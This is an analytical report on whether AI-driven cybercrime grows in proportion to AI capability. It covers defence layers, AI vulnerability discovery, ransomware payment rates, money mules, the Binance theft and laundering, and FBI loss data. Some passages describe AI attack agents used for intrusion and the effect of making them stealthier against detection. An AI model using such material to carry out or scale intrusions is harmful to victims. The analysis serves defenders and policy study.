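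In November, the NCSC said that today's agentic attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Martin reports that it also warned this may change if future ones are designed for stealth. In Lohn's example, cutting the detection rate from 5% to 1% would raise each attacker's chance of getting through all 15 layers from about one in 22,000 to about one in 14. That would help a gang far more than running a hundred times as many copies.

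There is little sign of such an improvement so far, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection. The NCSC thinks attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable. But as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) points out, detection helps only if defenders respond in time, and many incident responders are already overloaded.

### When layers fail together

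Layers are rarely as independent as Lohn's formula requires. An attacker with a stolen administrator password might be able to open the remote-access portal, switch off the antivirus software and unlock the backups. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a password, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at least a 63% chance of success, however many layers the organisation adds. A better defence would be to make the password useless on its own, for example by requiring a second proof of identity.

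Defenders also benefit because copies of a model share blind spots, so a million copies amount to fewer than a million independent attempts.

Lohn also assumes that every layer is equally strong, which makes the model more pessimistic for defenders than one with unequal layers. Two independent layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of all attempts. If one always held and the other always failed, the average failure rate would be the same but nothing would get through. An organisation with only one or two layers gains little from this. Lohn notes that a web service exposed to the internet may have few defences against some attacks, perhaps only a firewall or a check on what visitors type in.

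### One target or many

Lohn's formula gives the chance that one organisation suffers at least one breach. A criminal who doesn't care which organisation pays is more interested in the total number of intrusions:

*expected intrusions = number of targets × chance of breaching each one*

In this example, 100,000 organisations have three layers of defence each and another 100,000 have ten. Every layer fails 43% of the time, the attempts are independent, and nobody improves their defences. The criminals spread their attempts evenly within each group.

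| Attempts on each group | Intrusions, three layers | Intrusions, ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 795 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 7,951 | 22 |
| 1 million | 56,300 | 216 |
| 10 million | 99,975 | 2,138 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 19,400 |

Each row has ten times as many attempts as the one before. At first, intrusions also grow tenfold, an elasticity of 1. In the weaker group, growth slows once the criminals have tried every organisation, because more and more attempts go to victims they have already breached. Between 100,000 and 10 million attempts, the elasticity is about 0.55. Among organisations with ten layers, intrusions are still growing almost in proportion at 10 million attempts.

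A fixed set of layers therefore reduces the number of intrusions, by a factor of about 370 here, but intrusions still grow in proportion to attempts. Defenders must keep adding layers to cancel out that growth, and for a hundredfold rise in attempts, every organisation would need five or six more. This is much harder to achieve across a whole economy than in one company, and criminals can concentrate on the organisations that don't keep up.

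### Organisations with weak defences

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install security updates. In a British survey they cite, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. Many trailing-edge companies have avoided serious attacks because criminals haven't had time to attack everyone, not because their defences worked. The shortage of skilled criminals has acted as an extra layer of defence for them, and AI removes that layer.

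Large companies can be in this position too. On 6 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used web program, announced a serious flaw in it. The credit reporting agency Equifax began fixing its systems at once and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application on 13 May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax shut it down on 30 July.

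An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how Equifax managed its updates. It recommended automated tools and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on the recommendations. According to Murphy and Stone, the attackers worked for the Chinese state, so this was not a crime for profit. But a criminal could have used the same flaw. Finding a forgotten server is tedious work that copies of an AI can do for thousands of companies at once. Martin reports an NCSC warning that AI can find in minutes a lost access key that people might have overlooked for years.

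Murphy and Stone also report that companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after a successful attack. Criminals who break into many more companies will therefore make some of them harder to attack later. This could lower the elasticity of intrusions over several years, but it won't prevent the first wave of intrusions.

The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its security standards. According to KBY Technologies, the agency does not regard the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC advises organisations to take whatever they can off the internet and to update the rest within hours rather than days. Attackers would then have fewer exposed systems to target, however many copies of an AI they ran.

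### When attackers and defenders both use AI

So far only attackers have gained from AI. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when both sides put more effort into finding software flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws. The attacker finds some of them, and the defender finds and fixes some. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

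*usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has not found*

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number, the results are as follows:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

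At the start, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is usable, and doubling both sides' effort almost doubles the number of usable flaws. As the defender finds a larger share of the flaws, the attacker gains less from further effort on both sides. Once the defender finds more than half, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. The elasticity of usable flaws with respect to effort falls from about 1 to 0 and then turns negative.

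Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little because an invader can go round it, but completing the wall blocks that route. Their general model requires that a fully defended point can resist attack and that the defender has enough resources to cover every point. They doubt that the second condition holds for missile defence, where more missiles on both sides would probably keep helping the attacker. They leave phishing for later work. The model may not fit phishing well, since a company can't permanently fix weaknesses in its employees' judgement.

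The software model assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic pattern. For example, the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible when they use similar AI models.

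New flaws are a more serious problem, because defenders can reach the favourable end of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. Murphy and Stone note that companies constantly change their software and that even security fixes can introduce flaws. Their main objection is that the result assumes defenders invest. A company that ignores security stays at the top of the table while the attacker moves down.

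### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

AI has made finding flaws much easier for defenders. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). That is about a fifth of the number of such flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

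Project Glasswing is the largest test of whether defenders can keep up. In April, Anthropic began letting selected companies use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

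Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November its models had reported 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some of which the firms had not checked. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Less than a month earlier, the models had reported about 29,000 possible flaws and the firms had reviewed about 6,000, so the models had since added thousands and the firms had reviewed only a few hundred more.

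Even fewer flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's records. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of possible flaws grew by 45%, while recorded fixes rose by 7%, from 202 to 217. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and is a harsh critic of the project.

The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of recorded fixes, and says Anthropic updates its records only occasionally and in bulk. Maintainers also usually get about 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the gap between reported and fixed flaws already existed in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's figures of 1,596 reported flaws and 97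 known fixes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

Flaws are now easier to find, so the bottleneck has moved to the people who check the reports and fixes. Anthropic now sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck examined. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. AI can write fixes too, but Lakshmanan notes that these can create new security risks, so someone has to check them.

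Large software companies seem better able to handle the volume. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a November release in which Atlassian fixed 318 flaws, and another in which Google fixed 204 in Chrome. It does not report how many of these flaws AI found.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose AI lets the attacker and the defender each independently find 80 of a program's 100 flaws instead of 10. The attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 16 if the defender fixes all 80, but to about 74 if the defender has time to fix only 8. If both sides use the same AI model and find the same 80 flaws, the attacker is left with none when the defender fixes them all but 72 when the defender fixes only 8, so finding the same flaws helps the defender little without the time to fix them.

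There is some evidence that different researchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. It had predicted that if findings waited too long, someone else would find and fix the flaws first. The duplicates make up only about 4% of the total, and some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. But most findings haven't been reviewed, so the real overlap could be larger.

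Criminals have made little use of these discoveries so far. Of the 442 flaws VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. The attacks that worry the NCSC use familiar weaknesses, for which fixes or ordinary precautions already exist. Defenders would need to install existing fixes faster to reduce intrusions soon, and that depends on the companies using the software as well as on its makers.

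Defenders have one advantage in access, because Anthropic lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer safeguards. In one test of Claude Opus 5.5, users permitted to simulate attacks completed 34 of 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task. Criminals limited to open-weight models are some months behind, which gives defenders time to find flaws first. Defenders benefit only if they also fix those flaws before the criminals catch up.

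Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders still can't use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He points out that an attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, since a bad update or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says such systems are not yet reliable enough.

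According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the attackers' advantage is likely to be temporary. Easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but defenders adopted them too, and they became part of ordinary security testing. The same could happen with AI. But those tools needed a skilled person to run them, which limited how many organisations criminals could attack while defenders caught up. Criminals with capable AI agents can attack many more while defenders catch up.

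## What stands between a break-in and the money?

A criminal who has broken into a network still has to get paid, and this step limits how much many crimes can grow. Most victims of extortion refuse to pay, and banks can often reverse fraudulent transfers. Stealing cryptocurrency directly involves fewer obstacles, because the victim doesn't have to agree to pay and some coins have no issuer that could freeze them.

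### When attempts became almost free

Spam made criminal attempts almost free long before AI did. By the late 2000s, spammers were using botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected without the owners' knowledge, so sending another million emails cost them almost nothing.

Chris Kanich and colleagues measured what this email earned in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases but took no money. The botnet sent about 350 million of these emails in 26 days, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million emails. Their orders came to about $2,700.

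Earnings can grow in proportion to attempts even when very few attempts succeed. Ten times as many emails should bring in ten times as many sales, until filters improve or the same people keep getting the same offer. But even a huge number of attempts can earn very little, so a hundredfold rise in attempts may be less alarming than it sounds.

Spammers also needed a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in three months of spam, bought some of the advertised goods and noted which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and software in the study. A spammer who loses a web address can register another within minutes, but finding another willing bank takes much longer.

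These banks were a weak point rather than a bottleneck. One merchant account can process a great many sales, so spammers could grow without adding banks. Spammers were in trouble only if somebody persuaded a bank to drop them.

Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, describe how many such links one sale can involve. In their example, a spammer advertising fake designer handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a supplier, who in turn pays for internet addresses, phone numbers that pass text-message checks, and workers who solve the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Others provide the web hosting, process the customer's card and make the bag. Thomas and colleagues argue that defenders should attack these relationships as well as protect users, because breaking one can stop a whole operation.

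### Money mules

Criminals also had plenty of stolen bank passwords. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that the supply of passwords did not limit the thieves. American banks must refund customers for unauthorised transfers, and can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer if they discover it. A thief who simply sends a victim's money to another account is therefore likely to lose it.

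The thief needs a money mule, a person who receives stolen money in their account through a transfer that the bank can reverse, then sends it on in a form that the bank can't, such as cash. When the bank finds out, it takes the money back from the mule's account, so the mule may bear the loss. The bank will probably also close the account, which means the thief needs a steady supply of new mules.

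Suppose a gang recruits 20 money mules a month and each can pass on $3,000 before the bank steps in. The gang can move $60,000 a month, whether it has a hundred stolen passwords or a hundred thousand. Once it has enough passwords to keep the mules busy, stealing more adds almost nothing to its revenue, though it may gain a little by choosing the richest accounts.

Banks have less reason to reverse a payment when the customer got something for it. Thomas and colleagues place criminal businesses on a spectrum from selling goods to outright theft, and note that victims are more likely to get their money back in schemes closer to theft. Someone whose bank account has been emptied will almost certainly complain, while someone who received the fake handbag they ordered may never do so.

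### Cybercrime as a start-up

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and three co-authors drew on many such cases to explain why some cybercrimes grow and others don't (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021, *Silicon den*). They treat criminals as entrepreneurs. Their framework covers what has to exist before a crime can start, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime can grow, what slows that growth, why defenders may fail to stop it and where it reaches its limit.

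The framework suits the scaling argument well, because more copies of an AI affect its parts very differently. Applied to ransomware, it might look like this:

| Part of the framework | In ransomware | Likely effect of more AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Companies that depend on their data, and a way to collect money across borders | None |
| Barriers to entry | Hacking skill, and partners who trust a newcomer | Less need for skill, but no more trust |
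| Paths to scale | Automated attacks, and ransomware rented out to affiliates | Many more attacks at once |
| Bottlenecks | Negotiation and cash-out | Little, unless AI takes over this work too |
| Weak defenders | Companies that are slow to fix known flaws | More of them attacked |
| Saturation | Few companies left that are both vulnerable and willing to pay | Reached sooner |

According to a post about the framework on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, criminals can't raise money from investors, unlike other entrepreneurs, so their profits have to pay for new tools as well as their own wages. The post compares this to running a technology start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall.

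Slow payment makes the shortage of money worse. If a gang spends $5,000 a month and waits three months for its first ransom, it needs $15,000 to get started. A gang starting at a hundred times that size would need $1.5 million. An established gang could cover this with one or two large ransoms, so lack of money probably delays newcomers more than it limits the biggest gangs. Some criminals may also have a richer backer. One reader of the post suggested that states act as a kind of venture capitalist for cybercrime.

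In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe barriers of skill, trust and funding that keep most cybercrime from reaching mass scale. A buyer of hacking tools has to find an honest seller among swindlers, get the tools to work and then cash out. Crimes have generally grown large only after someone built shared services that customers could rent without technical skill.

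Running those services involves maintaining servers, answering customers and fixing faults. Collier and colleagues found that the tedium of this work leads to burnout and the closure of services. AI agents can take on this sort of work because most of it is routine computer administration, so the scaling argument is somewhat stronger here. They would do much less to reduce a buyer's fear of being cheated.

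### Victims who refuse to pay

After a break-in, extortion fails most often because the victim refuses to pay. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Among victims who did pay that quarter, the median payment was $400,000 and the average was $1,025,278.

Coveware helps companies respond to extortion, and its figures cover only the incidents it worked on that quarter, so they leave out victims who paid on their own, hired another firm or ignored the demand. Its clients are probably larger than the typical victim, since they could afford professional help, so other victims are likely to pay smaller sums. The sample's effect on the share who pay is harder to guess. Advisers may talk some clients out of paying, but companies that never considered paying might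 not have sought advice.

If a fifth of victims pay an average of $1.03 million, incidents bring in about $205,000 each on average. A few very large payments account for much of this, which makes revenue unpredictable. The median payment rose by 167% from the second quarter while the average fell by 45%, so the second-quarter figures must have been about $150,000 and $1.9 million. Coveware thinks that criminals are demanding more from medium-sized companies, while large companies are less willing to pay millions when their systems still work.

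The share of victims who pay matters as much to a gang as the number it breaks into. Suppose intrusions triple but the share who pay drops by half:

| | Before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Share of victims who pay | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Victims who pay | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Revenue, at an average of $1.03 million | $20.5 million | $30.8 million | 1.5 |

When the gang breaks into three times as many companies, its revenue rises by only half, an elasticity of about 0.37. If the average payment also fell by 45%, as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue would be about 18% lower than before. Harm would still roughly triple, because victims who refuse to pay still bear the cost of recovery.

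There is no evidence yet that more intrusions make victims less willing to pay. Coveware reports that payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but the change was within the usual variation and rates stayed near historic lows. These figures also predate the surge in attacks that many security firms reported in October.

There are reasons to expect a fall, though. Gangs increasingly steal data without encrypting anything, because encrypting a whole network takes a lot of work. This makes attacks quicker and easier to repeat but gives victims less reason to pay, because they can test a decryption key but can never be sure that the criminals deleted their data. In the autumn, someone leaked the internal chats of the extortion gang Silent Ransom Group, exposing several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret.

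When one gang breaks a promise, others can lose money too, because victims seldom know which criminals will keep their word. In Coveware's sample, no group accounted for more than 6% of cases, and criminals working alone had as large a share as any gang. If cheap AI brings in more newcomers with no record of honouring deals, victims may trust all extortionists less. AI agents can also make deals worthless by mistake, as the one behind the JadePuffer attack did when it lost its decryption key.

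Coveware expects a few gangs to respond by going back to encryption because it produces more predictable results. That would raise the share of victims who pay, but each victim would take more work.

Some campaigns are also limited by the number of suitable victims. Coveware says several gangs are now targeting senior partners at law firms, with emails and phone calls based on the partners' online profiles, and forecasts that most of the 100 largest American firms will have been affected by the end. Once the gangs have extorted most of these firms, they would have to move to smaller firms that can pay less, or to another industry where their methods may not work as well.

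### A gang with no time to collect

Even a victim who agrees to pay may have to wait. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, describes an American company that gave in to a ransomware gang's demands this autumn. When the company tried to pay, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," and promised to come back when it had capacity.

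The story is a single case, told by Guy Segal, chief executive of the security company Sygnia. It is still striking, because a gang would not normally put off collecting a ransom that the victim has agreed to pay. This gang had apparently broken into more companies than it could handle at a later stage. Segal's account doesn't make clear whether the gang was short of negotiators, people to handle payments or people to help victims unlock their files.

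A delay costs the gang nothing if the victim waits and then pays in full, but a backlog can grow quickly. The hypothetical gang with a hundred copies of an AI could negotiate with 25 victims a month. If it broke into 100 companies a month, the queue would grow by 75 each month. After four months, 300 companies would be waiting, enough to occupy the negotiators for a year. Few companies would stay offline that long, so most would rebuild their systems and no longer need the decryption key.

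Security firms are also short of people. Sygnia was so busy on 29 October that it turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June. A company that can't find anyone to help it recover may be more willing to pay, particularly if its files are encrypted. A surge in attacks could therefore raise the share of victims who pay, at least until security firms hire more staff.

### The Binance theft

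Cryptocurrency theft is the best counterexample to the idea that the difficulty of getting paid limits cybercrime. A thief who gets control of a wallet, an account on a cryptocurrency network, can send the coins elsewhere without negotiating a ransom or needing anyone at the victim's company to approve the payment.

On 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest such theft on record. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), the evidence suggests they had compromised the systems Binance uses to authorise payments from its internet-connected wallets. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that they emptied wallets on ten blockchains (the public ledgers that record who owns which coins) and took most of the money in about 20 minutes.

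The FBI blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. This makes the theft different from ordinary crime for profit, since North Korea uses stolen money to pay for weapons. However, the group steals in much the same way as other thieves and, like them, has to turn the coins into money.

Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. The headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) is stronger than the article's evidence, which is that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg AI may be helping the hackers choose which companies to rob. Neither claim shows that AI carried out this theft.

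The best-documented use of AI in the theft involved one of Binance's own internal tools, which the company says the attackers abused (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that they had spent months getting into the company's systems, with the help of fake job interviews and a tampered developer tool. An AI might have written the interview questions, but the months of preparation suggest that the pace of much of the work depended on the people being deceived. So although the theft is good evidence of how much money one intrusion can bring in, we can infer little from it about what a hundred times as much AI cognition would do.

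### How much of the money the thieves can use

About $1.8 billion of the haul was in dollar tokens, cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them worth one dollar each. An issuer can block any wallet that holds its tokens. Novaknown reports that Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million of its own three minutes later. Bitcoin and ether, the two best-known cryptocurrencies, have no issuer that can do this.

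Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 20 November the analysis firm Elliptic had traced the money as follows. The last row is the total minus the other two rows.

| On 20 November | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $6.43 billion | 100% |
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still in addresses linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Everything else | $1.23 billion | 19% |

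Some of the last $1.23 billion has presumably moved beyond the addresses Elliptic links to the theft. Changes in the coins' price may account for the rest.

Very little has gone back to Binance. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026) reports that the company said the day after the theft that it had begun recovering assets. Three weeks later, an independent investigator put the amount recovered at about $32 million, or 0.5% of the total, and Binance had not confirmed that figure. A council that oversees the Arbitrum network had moved the $32 million in coins out of the thieves' reach, but they remain locked until the network's members vote to release them.

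Freezing stolen funds therefore reduces criminals' revenue much more than it reduces harm. Binance had to replace everything its customers had lost, and did so by 13 November with its own money and its insurance funds. The thieves can keep at most 56% of what they took, before laundering fees.

The coins that nobody had frozen or seized were still worth about $3.6 billion, equal to 3,500 ransoms of the average size in Coveware's sample. If a fifth of victims pay, an extortion gang would need more than 17,000 intrusions to collect that much.

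### Does laundering limit the thieves?

The thieves still have to hide where the coins came from and exchange them for ordinary money. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the first few days they used about 12,000 wallets and made about 40,000 transactions, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, described the laundering as "on autopilot" and thought it was probably ordinary automation under human supervision rather than an AI agent. If a prepared program can already move coins faster than investigators can react, a more intelligent one may add little to this step.

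Extra speed could have helped the thieves at the start. If they had exchanged their dollar tokens for ether within 37 minutes, the issuers would have had nothing to freeze. But however fast an AI placed the orders, the thieves would still have needed people to sell them $1.8 billion of ether in that time, and such a large purchase would probably have pushed the price up sharply.

Later steps were much slower. Between 17 and 20 November, the thieves moved about $860 million of ether between wallets, mostly to new addresses, but converted only about $70 million of it to bitcoin. At that rate, it would take more than four months to convert the $2.35 billion still in linked addresses. They may have gone slowly on purpose, so this may not be the fastest they could convert it. About $149 million of bitcoin had also passed through coinjoins, which mix many people's payments to hide who paid whom.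 Elliptic saw few signs that anyone had turned the money into cash.

TraderTraitor may have been paid already. Michael Barnhart, who investigates North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, told Greig that the group quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers, who pay a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the launderers carry the risk of a freeze, and the group's income depends on what they will pay. They will presumably offer less when they expect to lose more of the coins, so a thief who brings them ten times as much may get less per coin.

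Smaller thefts follow a similar course. In April, hackers stole about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a project that offers cryptocurrency financial services without a bank. By 21 April, they had moved about $175 million of it into two new wallets and were sending it through services that hide its origin, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). Parts of the industry were trying to block them. The FBI attributes this theft to TraderTraitor too.

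North Korea accounts for almost 90% of the cryptocurrency that hackers are reported to have stolen in 2026, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. But the Binance theft is so large that it dominates any total for the year. The share is therefore weak evidence that only a state with years of laundering experience can handle such sums, or of how easily an ordinary gang could launder a few hundred thousand dollars.

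Other evidence suggests that smaller sums are fairly easy to launder. John Griffin, a blockchain researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the journalists' network ICIJ that cryptocurrency is very efficient for criminals compared with moving cash by car. He also thinks exchanges have an incentive to tolerate criminal customers because they bring in fees. More than a dozen former compliance workers at large exchanges told ICIJ and the Toronto Star that they could hardly keep up with criminals. Some services swap one cryptocurrency for another without checking the customer's identity.

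Investigators' attention is also limited. The Binance theft brought in the FBI, the Secret Service, several analysis firms and a court in Abu Dhabi, and Elliptic traced the money through more than 27,000 wallets. Copies of an AI would be best at committing many small thefts. Nobody could investigate each of 10,000 thefts of $500 that thoroughly, although together they would bring in $5 million.

### Small thefts of cryptocurrency

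Decentralised finance is particularly well suited to automated theft because programs called smart contracts hold and lend money without a bank, and their code is usually public. An agent that finds a flaw in one of these programs can sometimes break in and take the money in a single step.

Attempts at this are cheap. In an April article on AI and cryptocurrency security, Binance (2026) put the average cost of an AI-powered attack at about $1.22 per contract and expected it to fall by 22% every two months. A thief could therefore test 1,000 contracts for $1,220, and one success worth $10,000 would pay for the search eight times over. If the cost fell as predicted for a year, the same search would cost about $275.

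Cheap attempts had not yet led to a steady rise in thefts. Binance reported that hackers stole $3.6 billion from decentralised finance in 2020, $1 billion in 2025, and $621 million in April 2026 alone. About two thirds of the April thefts began with compromised access, often gained by deceiving someone, rather than with a flaw in a contract. Binance sells cryptocurrency services, so it has an interest in presenting the industry as safe. Hackers emptied Binance's own wallets six months after it reported that no major attack on a centralised exchange had succeeded so far that year.

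The supply of targets limits theft from smart contracts more than the difficulty of cashing out does. A thief can empty a contract only once, and a rival with the same AI model may find the same flaw first. Money tends to concentrate in a few popular contracts, whose owners have good reason to check them with AI too. A hundred times as many copies of the model could test a hundred times as many contracts, but most of the extra contracts would hold little money.

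### Which crimes have a narrow cash-out

Crimes differ in whether the victim has to agree to pay and in whether anyone can stop the money afterwards.

| Crime | Does the victim have to pay willingly? | Who can stop the money? | Cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank theft with stolen passwords | No | Banks, by reversing transfers | Narrow, because each mule can move only a little |
| Extortion over stolen data | Yes | Mainly the victim, by refusing | Narrow, because most victims refuse |
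| Extortion over encrypted files | Yes | Mainly the victim, by restoring its systems | Narrow, but less so when the victim has no backups |
| Theft of dollar tokens | No | The issuer, within minutes | Narrow, unless the thief exchanges them first |
| Theft of billions in bitcoin or ether | No | Exchanges and other services, when the thief converts the coins | Slow, and probably expensive |
| Small thefts of bitcoin or ether | No | Usually nobody in practice | Wide |

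When fraud victims send the money themselves, what the scammer needs to collect it depends on how they pay. A scammer who receives bank transfers needs money mules, just as a password thief does. One who persuades victims to pay in cryptocurrency needs only a wallet and a careless exchange, and Griffin has traced the proceeds of sophisticated impersonation scams through several large exchanges.

Criminals can move to crimes whose proceeds are easier to collect, which weakens the limit over time. Gangs that used to steal bank passwords could turn to ransomware when cryptocurrency let them collect payments without money mules. An extortion gang with too few negotiators could now have its AI agents search the networks it has already broken into for cryptocurrency wallets. Most ordinary companies probably own no cryptocurrency, so to get money from them the gang would still depend on an executive's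 decision to pay.

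## Has cybercrime grown in step with AI so far?

Cybercrime has grown much more slowly than AI's ability to commit it. In 2025, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete grew nearly sixfold, while the losses that victims reported to the FBI grew by 26%. Intrusions rose faster in the autumn of 2026, and a typical security firm counted about two thirds more of them in October than a year earlier. These figures don't disprove the scaling argument, because nobody knows how much criminals were using AI.

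### Small changes in 2025

If cybercrime kept pace with AI's ability, it should have risen sharply in 2025. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, equivalent to a 5.9-fold increase over a year. The NCSC, assessing the threat up to 2027, thought it almost certain that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

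The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded only moderate growth. The complaint totals below are from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the total losses are from Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and the cryptocurrency figures are from CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

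| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Reported losses | about $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Losses to fraud involving cryptocurrency | $9.2 billion | $11.3 billion | +22% |
| Losses through cryptocurrency cash machines | $246 million | $389 million | +58% |

Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. The money a fraud victim loses is also the criminal's income, before fees and any money that banks recover. The FBI's total is therefore a rough guide to both harm and criminal revenue, which a total of ransomware losses would not be.

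For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, there were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Even if all these frauds depended on AI and there were none like them in 2024, they would explain only about 15% of the rise in complaints and 21% of the rise in losses.

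iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that these figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. The figures could also be too high, since a fraudster who used AI to write a message might have written it without AI.

The average loss in an AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable. About 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, averaging about $118,000 per complaint.

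Online crime was also growing long before criminals had AI models. ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* lists 288,000 complaints in 2015, so complaints grew an average of 13% a year over the following decade. Much of that growth came in a jump during the pandemic, so the average is a poor guide to how many complaints there would have been in 2025 without AI.

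### What criminals told each other

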